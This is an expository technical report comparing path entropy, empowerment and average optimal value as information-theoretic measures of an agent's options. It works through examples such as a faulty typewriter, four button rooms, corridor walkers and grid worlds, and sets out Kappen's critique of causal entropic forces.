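# Path entropy, empowerment and average optimal value as measures of keeping options open

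## What the three measures need: choices, outcomes and information

Path entropy, empowerment and average optimal value are three mathematical measures of how many options a situation leaves open to an agent. In this literature, an agent is anything that chooses between actions, such as a person, a bacterium, a robot or a player in a board game. Keeping one's options open means preferring situations from which many different things could still follow. People do this when they save money with no purchase in mind, or pay extra for a ticket they can change. Each measure quantifies this preference, but the three often give conflicting results.

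The three measures come from different fields. Path entropy and empowerment use the mathematics of information that Shannon worked out in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948). Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed empowerment as a guide for adaptive systems in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005). Path entropy took on its present role in a physics paper, Wissner-Gross and Freer's *Causal Entropic Forces* (2013). Average optimal value belongs to the theory of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that studies agents pursuing rewards.

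### Why anyone would want a number that names no goal

The usual way to say which situations are good is to write a utility function, a rule that scores each situation by how well it serves some purpose. Each purpose needs its own function. In *Empowerment*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv looked for one that would work everywhere. They started with seemingly specific scores, such as the sugar concentration around a bacterium, a chimpanzee's rank in its group and the money in a bank account, and noticed that each gives its owner more options. Sugar gives a bacterium time to reach other places, rank gives a chimpanzee more choice of mates, and money buys more or less anything. Players of the board game Othello had found something similar in "mobility", the number of moves open to a player, which is worth having before anyone can see how the game will end.

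Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, point out that most people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even with no bottle in the house, and that they decide this without imagining their whole lives with and without one. Salge and colleagues call the common element in such preferences "preparedness". An organism cannot work out how every possible situation would affect its survival, so it would benefit from an easily computed proxy that separates promising situations from unpromising ones.

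Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, have a different reason. The agent may have a goal, but the observer does not know it. The observer may know the environment in which a system will run but not the exact rewards it will pursue, or may want to reason about future systems whose details nobody has settled. The paper starts from a view in philosophy that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals.

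A measure that doesn't depend on a goal can guide an agent that has no particular goal, or serve as an estimate for an observer who doesn't know what the agent wants. The same formula may not suit both uses.

The simplest way to measure an agent's options is to count its available actions, as mobility does. Klyubin and his co-authors reject this because different actions can have the same result, and the same action can have different results on different occasions. An agent has no control if its hundred actions all lead to one perceived result, but it has two options if it can reliably bring about either of two states it can tell apart. A better count therefore needs a description of how actions lead to outcomes, and a way of counting that accounts for chance.

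### States, actions, policies and horizon

A traveller can either wait or board a ferry that runs between the mainland and an island. This example has two states, mainland and island, and two actions, wait and board. A state describes the situation at one moment in enough detail to determine the probabilities of what comes next after each action. Waiting leaves the traveller in the same place. Boarding takes the traveller across with probability 0.9, and otherwise bad weather turns the ferry back. The transition probabilities give the probability of each possible next state for each state and action. For example, p(island | mainland, board) = 0.9 and p(mainland | mainland, board) = 0.1, where the bar means "given".

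A policy is a rule for choosing actions given what the agent has observed, such as "board on the mainland, wait on the island". A traveller who starts on the mainland and follows this policy is on the island after two steps with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99 (computed here), since a failed first crossing leaves time for another try. No plan fixed in advance does as well. "Board, then wait" succeeds with probability 0.9, and "board, then board again" with probability only 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, because the second crossing usually undoes the first. Plans fixed in advance are called open-loop, and plans whose actions may respond to what the agent sees on the way are called closed-loop. Most calculations of empowerment are open-loop, according to Salge and colleagues, largely because one can then treat a whole sequence of actions as a single action.

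The horizon is how many steps ahead a measure looks, two in the ferry example. In Klyubin and colleagues' grid world, an agent on an endless square grid can stay put or move to one of the four neighbouring cells at each step. It can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 cells in n steps, which is 5 cells for one step, 13 for two and 61 for five. A wall or movable box beyond those cells doesn't affect the count until the horizon is long enough to include it.

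Turner and colleagues replace the sharp cut-off with a discount rate γ (gamma) between 0 and 1. A reward one step away counts γ times as much as a reward now, a reward two steps away γ² times as much, and so on. At γ = 0.9 the weights 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … add up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so discounting works somewhat like a ten-step horizon with a gradual cut-off.

States, actions and transition probabilities are the core of a Markov decision process. In the usual version, as van Otterlo and Wiering describe it, the agent's actions control the state and the aim is to maximise some measure of performance. Turner and colleagues begin with a "rewardless" version, which has no aim. Path entropy and empowerment don't need an aim either, but path entropy requires specifying how the agent behaves by default, because otherwise the probabilities of the possible futures are undefined.

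### Measuring uncertainty and influence in bits

Information theory supplies the way of counting that copes with chance. Its basic quantity is entropy, the average uncertainty of a random outcome. For an outcome Y that takes the value y with probability p(y),

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y),

where the sum runs over all values y. The base-2 logarithm makes the unit the bit, the uncertainty in one fair coin toss. Four equally likely outcomes have an entropy of 4 × ¼ × 2 = 2 bits. Four outcomes with probabilities ½, ¼, ⅛ and ⅛ have ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + 2 × ⅛ × 3 = 1.75 bits (computed here), less than 2 because one of them is a good bet. An outcome that is certain has an entropy of zero.

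The other quantities are easiest to see in a textbook example, the faulty typewriter. Lecture notes from the University of Missouri–St. Louis describe one with 26 letter keys, each of which prints either its own letter or the next one in the alphabet with equal probability (Z prints Z or A). Let X be the key the typist strikes and Y the letter on the page. If the typist strikes every key equally often, every letter appears equally often, so H(Y) = log₂ 26 ≈ 4.70 bits.

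Conditional entropy is the uncertainty about Y that remains, on average, once X is known:

H(Y|X) = −Σ p(x) Σ p(y|x) log₂ p(y|x),

with the outer sum over x and the inner one over y. Whichever key the typist strikes, two letters remain equally likely, so H(Y|X) = 1 bit.

Mutual information is the difference between the two, the number of bits that knowing one variable removes from the uncertainty about the other:

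I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X).

For the typewriter, the mutual information is 4.70 − 1 = 3.70 bits. Mutual information is symmetric, so one can also calculate it by working back from the page to the key. Lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh do this for a variant with 27 keys, on which a printed B is equally likely to have come from the A, B or C key. The uncertainty about the key is log₂ 27 bits before seeing the page and log₂ 3 bits afterwards, so the mutual information is log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 bits.

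Rearranging the formula gives H(Y) = I(X;Y) + H(Y|X). When X is an agent's action and Y the outcome, this splits the uncertainty of the outcome into a controlled part, I(X;Y), which is the information the outcome shares with the action, and a noise part, H(Y|X), which is the uncertainty left once the action is known. The typewriter's 4.70 bits consist of 3.70 controlled bits and 1 bit of noise. Path entropy and empowerment differ largely in how they treat the noise part.

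Mutual information depends on the typist as well as on the machine. If the typist only ever strikes E, the page shows E or F at random. H(Y) is then 1 bit, H(Y|X) is also 1 bit, and the mutual information is zero, although the machine is the same as before. Channel capacity removes this dependence by taking the largest mutual information over all ways of choosing the input:

C = max I(X;Y), over all input probabilities p(x).

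The capacity of the 26-key typewriter is at most log₂ 26 − 1 = log₂ 13 ≈ 3.70 bits, because the entropy of the printed letter cannot exceed log₂ 26 and its conditional entropy given the key struck is 1 bit however the typist behaves. Striking all 26 keys equally often achieves this maximum. Lecture notes from the University of Verona get the same figure with a typist who uses only every other key (A, C, E and so on). No two of those 13 keys can print the same letter, so the reader can always tell which one the typist struck.

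That suggests reading a capacity of C bits as 2^C distinguishable choices, which is 13 for the typewriter. Ohio State University's *Ralph's channel* (2019) takes the idea from Cover and Thomas's textbook, where it applies to many uses of the channel. The number of distinguishable signals grows exponentially with the number of uses, and capacity is the exponent. The typewriter also offers 13 distinguishable choices on a single keystroke, but a machine with a capacity of half a bit does not offer 1.4 distinct choices on a single press.

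Randomness need not reduce capacity. The Verona notes include a channel with two inputs, each of which leads at random to one of two outputs. The inputs share no outputs, so anyone who sees the output knows which input produced it, and the capacity is a full bit.

Capacity also requires that the sender control the input. A barometer's needle shares information with tomorrow's weather, but pushing the needle does not change the weather. Klyubin and colleagues point out that mutual information does not show which variable controls the other, because it is the same in both directions. When the input is an agent's action, the probabilities p(y|x) must therefore be those that hold when the agent sets x itself. Given these probabilities, the standard Blahut–Arimoto algorithm finds the capacity by repeatedly adjusting the input distribution, so the calculation does not rely on the symmetry that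 made the typewriter easy.

### Four rooms

The test cases for all three measures are four invented rooms, small enough to work through by hand. In each room, the agent must press exactly one button, once. The outcome is immediate and permanent.

| Room | Buttons | What a press does | Possible outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable four-way switchboard | 4 | Each button always gives its own outcome | 4 |
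| Roulette room | 4 | Every button gives the same uniform draw, 1/16 for each outcome | 16 |
| Faulty four-way switchboard | 4 | Each button gives its own outcome or the next one round, ½ each | 4 |
| Reliable two-way switch | 2 | Each button always gives its own outcome | 2 |

Suppose each button on the two switchboards lights a red, green, blue or white lamp, and the lamp stays lit for good. On the reliable board, button 1 lights red, button 2 green, button 3 blue and button 4 white. On the faulty board, button 1 lights red or green, button 2 green or blue, button 3 blue or white, and button 4 white or red. The faulty board is the broken typewriter with four keys. The roulette room has a wheel with 16 numbered pockets, and all four buttons spin it in the same way.

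The agent knows the odds in every room, and it can see the outcome and tell it apart from every other. Being able to distinguish outcomes matters for empowerment, which counts only influence that the agent can perceive. The outcomes are not labelled good or bad. Because the outcome is permanent and the agent cannot press again, the calculation has only one step. Open-loop and closed-loop plans are therefore the same, and a longer horizon adds no choices.

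Counting alone does not settle how the rooms compare. Three of them have the same number of buttons. The roulette room has by far the most possible outcomes, but the agent there cannot influence which one it gets. Counting only the outcomes that some button guarantees gives scores of four, zero, zero and two, so the faulty switchboard ties with the roulette room even though the switchboard's buttons do affect the outcome.

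The three measures use the same table of odds in different ways. Path entropy is the uncertainty about everything that happens in the room when the agent presses the buttons in a stated default way. Empowerment is the most information, in bits, that the choice of button could share with the outcome, over all ways of choosing. Average optimal value is how well the agent would do on average across many possible goals if it pressed the best button for each.

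## The case for path entropy

Path entropy comes from statistical physics, where differences in entropy can produce forces. A long flexible molecule can curl up in an enormous number of ways but can lie straight in only one. Random jostling therefore nearly always leaves it curled, and pulling its ends apart meets resistance even though the ends do not attract each other. Physicists call each detailed arrangement of the molecule a microstate, and the coarse description (here, the distance between the ends) a macrostate. The resistance is an entropic force, which equals the temperature times the slope of the entropy and points towards macrostates with more microstates.

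### Paths as microstates

Wissner-Gross and Freer kept this recipe and changed what counts as a microstate. In their version a microstate is a whole path x(t), the record of every position and momentum in the system from now until a horizon τ (tau). They group paths by where they begin, so that all paths from the same state x(0) form one macrostate X. Each macrostate then corresponds to one present situation, and its entropy measures how varied the futures of that situation are:

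S_c(X, τ) = −k_B ∫ Pr(x(t) | x(0)) ln Pr(x(t) | x(0)) Dx(t).

This is the previous section's entropy formula with the sum replaced by an integral over all possible paths, denoted by Dx(t). Boltzmann's constant k_B and the natural logarithm give the result in physicists' units, and dividing by k_B ln 2 converts it to bits. Pr(x(t) | x(0)) is the probability that the system follows the path x(t) from the starting state x(0), averaged over everything its surroundings might do in the meantime. *Entropically Driven Agents* (Andrecut, 2025) still uses the formula and describes it as "a measure of diversity of future options available to an agent".

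The causal entropic force follows the same pattern as the tug of the molecule:

F(X₀, τ) = T_c ∇S_c(X, τ), taken at the present state X₀.

The gradient ∇S_c points in the direction in which path entropy rises fastest, and its size is the steepness of the rise. The force has only two free parameters. The horizon τ sets how far ahead the paths run, and the "causal path temperature" T_c sets the strength of the force. Physicists had already defined entropies over paths, but some of those depended on quantities averaged over the whole path, which can describe a system's large-scale behaviour without specifying how its parts move. Wissner-Gross and Freer grouped the paths by their present state, which allowed them to treat the gradient as a force acting on the system in that state.

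For example, suppose a walker in a row of five cells moves left or right with equal probability at each step, except that each end cell has only one exit. Over a horizon of two steps, the middle cell has four equally likely paths, so its path entropy is 2 bits. From a cell next to an end, the first step adds 1 bit, and the second adds 1 bit if the walker moved towards the middle or nothing if it moved to the end, so the total is 1 + ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 1.5 bits. From an end cell, the first step is forced and the second adds 1 bit. The path entropies along the row (computed here) are 1, 1.5, 2, 1.5 and 1 bits, so the force pushes the walker towards the middle from either side.

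Wissner-Gross and Freer list three limits in which the force vanishes. If the system's dynamics are translationally symmetric, every starting position has the same path entropy, so there is no gradient. As τ shrinks to zero, paths have no time to diverge. If the system and its environment are both deterministic, each starting state has only one future. Because of this last limit, path entropy can measure an agent's options only if a source of randomness stands in for the agent's choices. For example, a position in a board game without dice has many possible continuations, but its path entropy is positive only if the moves are selected randomly.

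In Wissner-Gross and Freer's own model that source is heat. A reservoir at temperature T_r jolts each "forced" coordinate of the system (each one the causal entropic force acts on) at short regular intervals, and each jolt is a draw from a bell curve centred on zero. From this they derive a formula for the force on coordinate j:

F_j(X₀, τ) = −(2T_c/T_r) ∫ f_j(0) Pr(x(t) | x(0)) ln Pr(x(t) | x(0)) Dx(t).

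Here f_j(0) is the initial random force along a path. Each path's initial direction is weighted by −Pr ln Pr, the path's contribution to the path entropy. Wissner-Gross and Freer read the result as an average of short-term directions, weighted by the diversity of the long-term paths they open up. This diversity covers every moving part of the system, including parts on which the force does not act. They suggest that in practice an agent could estimate the force by sampling many random futures from a learned model of its world.

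### Four simulations

The strongest evidence for the idea came from four computer simulations of simple mechanical systems. In the simplest, a particle in a two-dimensional box moved to the centre. Wissner-Gross and Freer argue that it did so because the centre is farthest from the walls and so leaves the most paths open to random motion. They contrast this with ordinary diffusion, in which the particle's average position drifts to the centre but its most likely position stays where it started.

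The next system was a cart with a pole hinged to it, a standard test in control engineering and a common model of walking upright. The force acted only on the cart. The pole started out hanging down, and the cart swung it up and kept it balanced. Swinging an upright pole to any other angle takes little energy, so more paths are open from there. Wissner-Gross and Freer also considered why the pole should not spin continuously, which would take it through every angle too. They argued that a spinning pole keeps turning in one direction, which limits the range of angular momenta it can reach.

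The other two simulations copied experiments on animals. In the tool-use puzzle, a large disc stood for the animal and a small disc sat inside a tube too narrow for the large one to enter. Another small disc lay outside. The large disc, driven by the causal entropic force, knocked the loose disc into the tube, where it hit the trapped disc and freed it. The large disc could then push the freed disc directly. In the cooperation puzzle, two discs in separate compartments each had a handle. A string joined the handles and wound round a bar that held a third disc out of reach. Pushing on both handles at once moved the bar far more than pushing on one. The two discs started at unequal distances from their handles, so they had to time their pushes, and the force acted on each independently. They lined up, pushed together and brought the third disc within reach.

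These behaviours appeared only when the energy scale of the force, k_B T_c, was larger than the system's typical energy, such as the energy needed to lift the hanging pole, and the horizon τ was longer than its typical timescale, such as the time the pole takes to swing through half a circle. Both are plausible requirements for anything that looks ahead, but they mean that the force has to be tuned to each system to produce these behaviours.

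Wissner-Gross and Freer believed this was the first time a simple physical process had passed such animal tests. The simulations included no definition of a tool and no reward for reaching anything. The same formula with the same two parameters covered a particle, a pole and a pair of cooperating discs. They therefore proposed causal entropic forces as a possible general model of adaptive behaviour, in which agents "compete to consume future histories" much as organisms compete for material resources. They argued that an agent that keeps many futures open is ready for unforeseen changes in its environment.

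### Kappen's objection

Later the same year Kappen (2013), in *Comment*, argued that Wissner-Gross and Freer's definition gives zero force in systems whose next state is the current state, plus a push that may depend on that state in any way, plus Gaussian noise. Such systems include classical mechanics with added noise and, by his account, all of their four simulations.

He begins by splitting the path entropy into single steps. In such a system the next state depends only on the current one, so the uncertainty about a whole path is the sum of the uncertainties about each step along it:

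S(x₀) = s₀(x₀) + Σ (average of s_t(x_t) over the states x_t reachable from x₀),

where the sum runs over the later steps and s_t(x) is the entropy of the next state for a system that is in state x at time t. The corridor calculation used the same rule when it averaged 1 bit and 0 bits for the second step.

For Gaussian noise of variance ν in one dimension, the one-step entropy is ½ log₂(2πeν) bits, which depends on the width of the bell curve but not on its centre. Doubling the typical size of the jolts quadruples ν and so adds exactly 1 bit per step (computed here as ½ log₂ 4 = 1). Gravity, springs and the cart's current speed all shift the centre without changing the width.

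If the noise is the same in every state, every s_t is therefore a constant, and its average doesn't depend on which states the system is likely to visit. The sum is then the same for every starting state x₀, so every state has the same path entropy and the slope is zero.

This can happen even when there are walls. Suppose a walker in an end cell of the corridor can now step into the wall, which leaves it where it is. Each cell then has two equally likely next positions, so all five cells score 2 bits over two steps (computed here). A walker next to the wall has less room than one in the middle, but both now have the same path entropy.

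The same result follows from Wissner-Gross and Freer's formula for the force (worked out here). With Gaussian jolts, the logarithm of a path's probability depends only on the squares of its jolts. Each path that begins with a jolt to the left can be paired with one that begins with an equal jolt to the right and has the same jolts afterwards. The two paths have the same weight and begin in opposite directions, so their contributions to the force cancel, even if one leads to a dead end and the other to open space. The "diversity of long-term paths" in the verbal reading has no effect on the weights.

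*Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2024), a later text on the physics of random systems, reaches the same intermediate step without mentioning the dispute. In its derivation, random fluctuations are the only source of uncertainty about a path from a given start, so their amplitude determines the entropy of the paths. The derivation also assumes that the amplitude does not depend on the state.

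Kappen anticipates two objections. The first is that the walls matter, because if they absorbed the particle, some probability would be lost and path entropy could depend on how close to a wall the particle started. He replies that Wissner-Gross and Freer describe their collisions as elastic. A path that bounces is the mirror image of the path that would have continued through the wall, and reflection does not change its entropy.

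Kappen's reply depends on whether the record of a path includes momentum (computed here). A particle that starts at rest almost against a wall can reach a nearby point directly or by bouncing, and a record of only its position after each jolt can't distinguish the two. The bell curve of its possible positions folds into half the space, which lowers the entropy of the step by almost 1 bit. This loss doesn't occur in the middle of a large box, so a position-only version of path entropy would push the particle away from walls. But a particle that bounces travels farther in the same time and arrives faster, so including momentum in the record distinguishes the two routes and restores the missing bit. Wissner-Gross and Freer define their paths over position and momentum, so Kappen's reply holds under their definition.

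The other possible explanation, hidden variables, is more general. If some variables are hidden, what an observer sees at one moment no longer determines the probabilities of what comes next, and the path entropy no longer splits into one-step terms. Kappen allows that this might explain the tool-use and cooperation results. He does not think it can explain the particle or the pole, and he points out that the original paper never mentions hidden variables as a requirement. This explanation is also hard to reconcile with Wissner-Gross and Freer's statement that they measure diversity over all the moving parts of the system.

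His conclusion applies to calculations with any fixed time step. He considers the original description incomplete for continuous time, because path entropy then diverges and needs a reference process that Wissner-Gross and Freer do not specify.

Wissner-Gross and Freer do not appear to have published a reply. In another comment from the same year, *Comment on Phys. Rev. Lett. 110, 168702 (2013)*, Canessa (2013) claimed priority for the main relations, which he had derived from a simpler thermodynamic model a decade earlier, and called the claim about maximising the diversity of future paths "only partially true". His comment does not close the gap that Kappen identified. The simulations did produce the behaviours, but if Kappen is right, something other than path entropy as defined must have produced them. The most likely cause is the way the simulations estimated path probabilities, since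 an estimate that uses only part of the record can make the walls matter again.

*Intelligence of agents produces a structural phase transition in collective behaviour* (Hornischer, Herminghaus and Mazza, 2017) shows how much the estimate can matter. It starts from the same entropy formula but does not calculate the exact probability of each path. Instead, the program generates random imaginary trajectories for each simulated agent and measures how widely each trajectory spreads around its own average position. Trajectories that run into a neighbour spread less, so the agent moves in the directions in which the wide-ranging ones set off. As the trajectories lengthened from 0.8 to 10.8 agent diameters, a crowd of 800 agents changed from scattered individuals to short chains, then to a labyrinth and finally to a honeycomb of cells. The paper is not presented as an answer to Kappen, and it is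 not one, because spread is a different quantity from path entropy. It does suggest that room to move, which is what most people would mean by having options in a box, can drive behaviour if measured directly.

### Where the number of options really differs

Kappen's argument applies when every state has the same amount of randomness. If states differ in how many choices they offer, path entropy differs too, as in the first version of the corridor.

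In the model in Mann and Garnett's *The entropic basis of collective behaviour* (2014), agents face a branching tree of choices, and every complete path through the tree has the same probability. In a toy example, a group chooses between two doors. One leads to four further options and the other to just one, but nobody knows which is which. Four of the five complete paths lie behind the first door, so each agent goes through it with probability 4/5. That door is the same for every member of the group, so their choices tend to agree. From the paper's formula, eight agents all choose the same door with probability (4⁸ + 1)/5⁸ ≈ 0.17, compared with 2/2⁸ ≈ 0.008 if each tossed a coin (computed here). Mann and Garnett suggest that this could help explain why animals and people stick together in groups. They suppose only that evolution has favoured social rules that tend to keep the group's path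 entropy high, not that individuals calculate entropies.

The example also shows that the default behaviour affects path entropy even when the options stay the same. If all five paths are equally likely, the path entropy of a single agent's choice is log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits. If the agent instead tosses a fair coin to choose a door and then picks at random among the options behind it, the entropy is 1 + ½ × 2 + ½ × 0 = 2 bits (both figures computed here).

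Other models apply path entropy to what an agent would encounter along the way. In *Environmental path-entropy and collective motion* (2023), each of 50 simulated agents looks ahead over a tree of its possible moves, then turns to maximise the entropy of the environmental states it would pass through. The agents line up and move together. Adding a little noise to their movements improves their alignment, but the alignment breaks down as the noise grows.

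### The maximum occupancy principle

In the most developed recent version, the agent chooses its own behaviour, which removes the need for a default. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, call it the maximum occupancy principle. An agent that follows it picks the policy π that maximises

V_π(s) = E[ Σ γᵗ ( α H(A | s_t) + β H(S′ | s_t, a_t) ) ],

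where E is the average over everything that might happen from state s onwards, the sum runs over all future steps t, and γ is the discount rate from the previous section. The first entropy, H(A | s_t), is the uncertainty about the agent's next action under its own policy, so it is large when the agent acts unpredictably and has many actions to choose from. The second, H(S′ | s_t, a_t), is the uncertainty about the next state once the agent has acted. Separate weights set how much each counts: α must be positive, and β can be zero or more. Setting β to zero leaves only the variety of the agent's own behaviour, and a positive β also rewards noise in the world.

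This objective makes an agent protect its future even though it has no term for survival. With α = 1, β = 0 and γ = 0.9, the weights of all the steps again add up to 10 (the values that follow were calculated for this report). A state that offers two actions at every step for ever is worth up to 10 × 1 = 10 bits. A state that offers sixteen actions once, followed by a permanent dead end with a single action, is worth log₂ 16 = 4 bits. The agent prefers the first state because it keeps offering choices. The agent also behaves predictably when it has to. If only one action avoids starvation, nearly all of the future variety depends on taking that action, so the best policy takes it almost every time.

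Unlike the path entropy in Kappen's argument, the action term depends on the state, because states differ in how many actions they allow. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues show that this dependence can easily disappear. Many reinforcement-learning methods reward entropy relative to a default policy, which in the simplest case chooses uniformly at random. The action term then becomes H(A | s) − ln |A(s)|, where |A(s)| is the number of available actions, and its maximum is zero however many actions are available. Under that objective the agent moves at random and ignores dead ends.

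The case for valuing variety rests partly on how animals behave and partly on problems with treating reward as the goal. Infants babble and wave their limbs without any apparent payoff, and few people would accept that the sole aim of living things is to collect food or money. Designers who write reward functions for machines also face an arbitrary choice. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner could maximise the weight of dust, the volume of dust, its energy efficiency or some mixture. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues therefore propose that an agent eats to have the energy to keep moving, rather than moving in order to eat, and that it stays alive because dead agents visit no new states.

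A theorem supports the choice of entropy. Suppose the gain from a transition depends only on its probability p, falls as p rises, and changes smoothly with p, and suppose the expected gain from a two-step path equals the sum of the expected gains from its steps. The only function that meets these conditions is C(p) = −k ln p with k positive, and its average is entropy. This is a good argument for measuring occupancy by entropy if one wants a measure that adds up over time. But it assumes that occupying many paths is valuable, and the support for that assumption is the observation about living things, which a defender of rewards could explain in other ways. For example, exploration may later lead to food.

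### Scoring the four rooms

The simplest default for the four rooms is to press every button equally often. Wissner-Gross and Freer's paths consist of states, so the path in each room is just the lamp or pocket that comes up. All the scores below are this report's own calculations.

| Room | Chance of each outcome | Path entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable four-way switchboard | ¼ for each of 4 lamps | 4 × ¼ × 2 = 2 bits |
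| Roulette room | 1/16 for each of 16 pockets | 16 × 1/16 × 4 = 4 bits |
| Faulty four-way switchboard | ¼ × ½ + ¼ × ½ = ¼ for each of 4 lamps | 4 × ¼ × 2 = 2 bits |
| Reliable two-way switch | ½ for each of 2 outcomes | 2 × ½ × 1 = 1 bit |

Under path entropy, the roulette room ranks highest because the wheel's randomness counts as much as the agent's. The two four-way switchboards tie, even though the agent can choose the colour on one and can only narrow it down to two on the other.

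The scores depend heavily on the default behaviour. If the agent always presses the first button, they become 0, 4, 1 and 0 bits, in the order of the table. Only the roulette room keeps its score, because the agent's behaviour never affected the wheel. The scores also depend on what the path records. If it includes the button as well as the outcome, random pressing gives 2, 6, 3 and 1 bits, and the faulty switchboard scores higher than the reliable one. The maximum occupancy principle with both weights set to 1 gives the same scores for a single press.

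## The case for empowerment

Empowerment is the largest amount of an outcome's uncertainty that an agent can control. It therefore excludes the randomness of the roulette wheel, which made the roulette room rank first under path entropy.

### From the agent's actions to its own sensors

Klyubin and colleagues start from the psychologist James Gibson, who argued that animals see places in terms of what they can perceive and do there. Their agent accordingly has actuators, which act on the world, and sensors, which report on it. The agent carries out a sequence of n actions and then reads its sensors once. They treat the sequence as the input of a channel and the reading as its output. Everything in between, such as walls, weather and other agents, determines the probability p(s|aⁿ) of each reading s after each sequence aⁿ. The n-step empowerment of the agent's present situation is the capacity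 of this channel:

E = max I(Aⁿ; S), over all input probabilities p(aⁿ),

where Aⁿ is the action sequence and S the sensor reading after the last action. The score is zero if the agent perceives the same thing whatever it does. Klyubin and colleagues compress the idea into a motto, "everything else being equal, keep your options open."

Empowerment depends on the agent's sensor as much as on its actuators. In an experiment by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, the endless grid contains an agent and a box, and the sensor reports the agent's position. Far from the box, the agent's five-step empowerment is log₂ 61 ≈ 5.93 bits. If the box cannot move, it blocks some routes, and empowerment next to it falls as low as 5.86 bits, which corresponds to 58 reachable cells. If the agent can push the box and the sensor also reports the box's position, empowerment rises to as much as 7.79 bits, or about 220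 distinguishable combinations of agent and box positions (both counts computed here). If the agent can push the box but cannot perceive it, empowerment is 5.93 bits everywhere, as though the box did not exist. The agent can bring about the same states of the world whether or not it perceives the pushable box, but it can tell more of them apart when it does. Their 2008 paper, *Keep Your Options Open*, accordingly describes empowerment as the options "available and visible to the organism."

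The agent must also know enough about its starting point. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, describe an agent that can move in four directions on an endless grid. If it knows its coordinates, its four moves lead to four predictable readings, so its one-step empowerment is 2 bits. If it has no idea where it is, it cannot predict the reading after any move, so it calculates its empowerment as zero.

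The same paper gives some psychological support for insisting on control. It cites Seligman's work on learned helplessness, which holds that people learn to avoid situations where their actions seem to have random effects or none, and can suffer psychologically if forced to stay in them. It also cites studies in which people doing a control task associated low empowerment with frustration and performed better when their empowerment was high. People would therefore probably dislike the roulette room, which path entropy ranks highest. This evidence is weaker than it looks, though, since people in a control task may dislike losing control only because it stops them from completing the task.

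### Why the score uses capacity

Plain mutual information would also remove the noise, but it depends on how the agent behaves, as with the typist who only ever strikes E. Klyubin and colleagues wanted to measure what the agent could do, which can differ greatly from what it does. Capacity gives two agents with opposite habits the same score in the same situation.

A neutral default, such as pressing every button equally often, would not solve the problem. Suppose 99 buttons on a panel light a red lamp and one lights a blue lamp. An agent that presses at random nearly always gets red, and the mutual information between button and lamp is only 0.08 bits. The capacity is 1 bit, because the agent could press the blue button half the time (both figures computed here). Klyubin and colleagues point out that an agent may group all action sequences with the same effect into one "meta-action". The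 panel then has two meta-actions, and making 50 copies of either button would not change its capacity.

Capacity also requires the agent to control the input, which someone who only watches a barometer does not do. Salge and colleagues add that the calculation assumes the agent can choose freely, unrestricted by habit or strategy.

### Counting reachable states

In a deterministic world, the formula reduces to a count. Each action sequence has exactly one result, so no uncertainty remains once the sequence is known, and the noise part H(S|Aⁿ) is zero. Empowerment is then the maximum of H(S), the entropy of the sensor reading alone. Entropy is largest when all possible readings are equally likely, and the agent can always arrange this by picking one sequence for each reading and choosing among those sequences with equal probability. If N readings are reachable,

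E = log₂ N.

In a maze of 10 × 10 cells, Klyubin and colleagues found five-step empowerment ranging from 3.46 to 5.52 bits, which corresponds to 11 to 46 reachable cells (computed here). Empowerment was highest where many corridors open up. With a horizon of ten steps, cells with high empowerment also tended to have a short average distance to the other cells. An agent can calculate its ten-step empowerment from the part of the maze within ten moves, whereas the average distance depends on the whole maze.

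This is the best evidence for empowerment as a guide that takes little computation. Salge and colleagues add that nobody has worked out when the link between local and global properties holds, and that it fails if the world beyond the horizon differs sharply from the world within it. Empowerment and the average distance between cells can also diverge for good reasons. If a predator enters the maze, and death is treated as a state in which every action has the same effect, then empowerment is zero at death and falls in cells from which many routes lead to the predator, but the average distance between cells does not change.

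### A score for situations and a rule for moving

The input probabilities that achieve capacity are used to calculate empowerment, not to tell the agent how to act. For the reliable four-way switchboard they are ¼ for each button, but empowerment does not require the agent to press buttons at random. The 2005 paper left some room for confusion, since it described these probabilities as the ones an agent should follow to put the most information into its sensors. Salge and colleagues later clarified that the agent only calculates how it could affect the world, and that its actual choices follow a different distribution. More recently, *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026), which considers robots meant to increase people's influence, calls the maximiser "a device for scoring the state",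 as opposed to a model of what the person will do.

Behaviour therefore needs a separate rule. Karl, Bayer and van der Smagt (2015), in *Efficient Empowerment*, describe the simplest one, in which the agent predicts the next state after each available action and takes the action that leads to the state with the highest empowerment. If actions have uncertain results, Salge and colleagues average over them:

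expected empowerment of action a = Σ p(x′|a) E(x′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states x′.

For example, suppose a corridor has a door to each of the four rooms. An agent that follows this rule enters the room with the reliable four-way switchboard, which has the highest capacity. Pressing any of the four buttons there has a permanent result, after which the agent can change nothing, so all four lead to states with zero empowerment. The rule therefore doesn't favor any button, and the agent needs something else, such as a goal or a coin toss, to choose one (worked out here).

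The average in the formula also assumes that the agent will find out which state it has reached. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to either of two rooms. Each room has two buttons that each reliably light a different lamp, but the wiring in one room is reversed. Each room offers 1 bit, so the expected empowerment is 1 bit. If the agent cannot tell the rooms apart, each button is equally likely to light either lamp, so the agent has no control over which one lights (computed here). Salge and colleagues distinguish averaging the empowerment of each state from computing empowerment from the averaged probabilities. They call the first the most straightforward choice, but do not claim that it is the only one.

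An agent that looks only one move ahead can seem to plan, because the score of each next state already accounts for many later steps. The 2014 paper tested this in a small world of blocks, where a stream of lava separated the agent from most of the ground. The agent had twelve actions, such as moving, picking up a block and putting one down. Fifteen steps allow about 1.5 × 10¹⁶ sequences (computed here), so the program estimated each score by running 1,000 random sequences and counting the different places where the agent ended up. The agent usually picked up a block of earth, placed it over the lava and crossed, although the program contained no goal of reaching the other side. Picking up the block raised the agent's score because some 15-step sequences could now include building a bridge, and placing it raised the score again.

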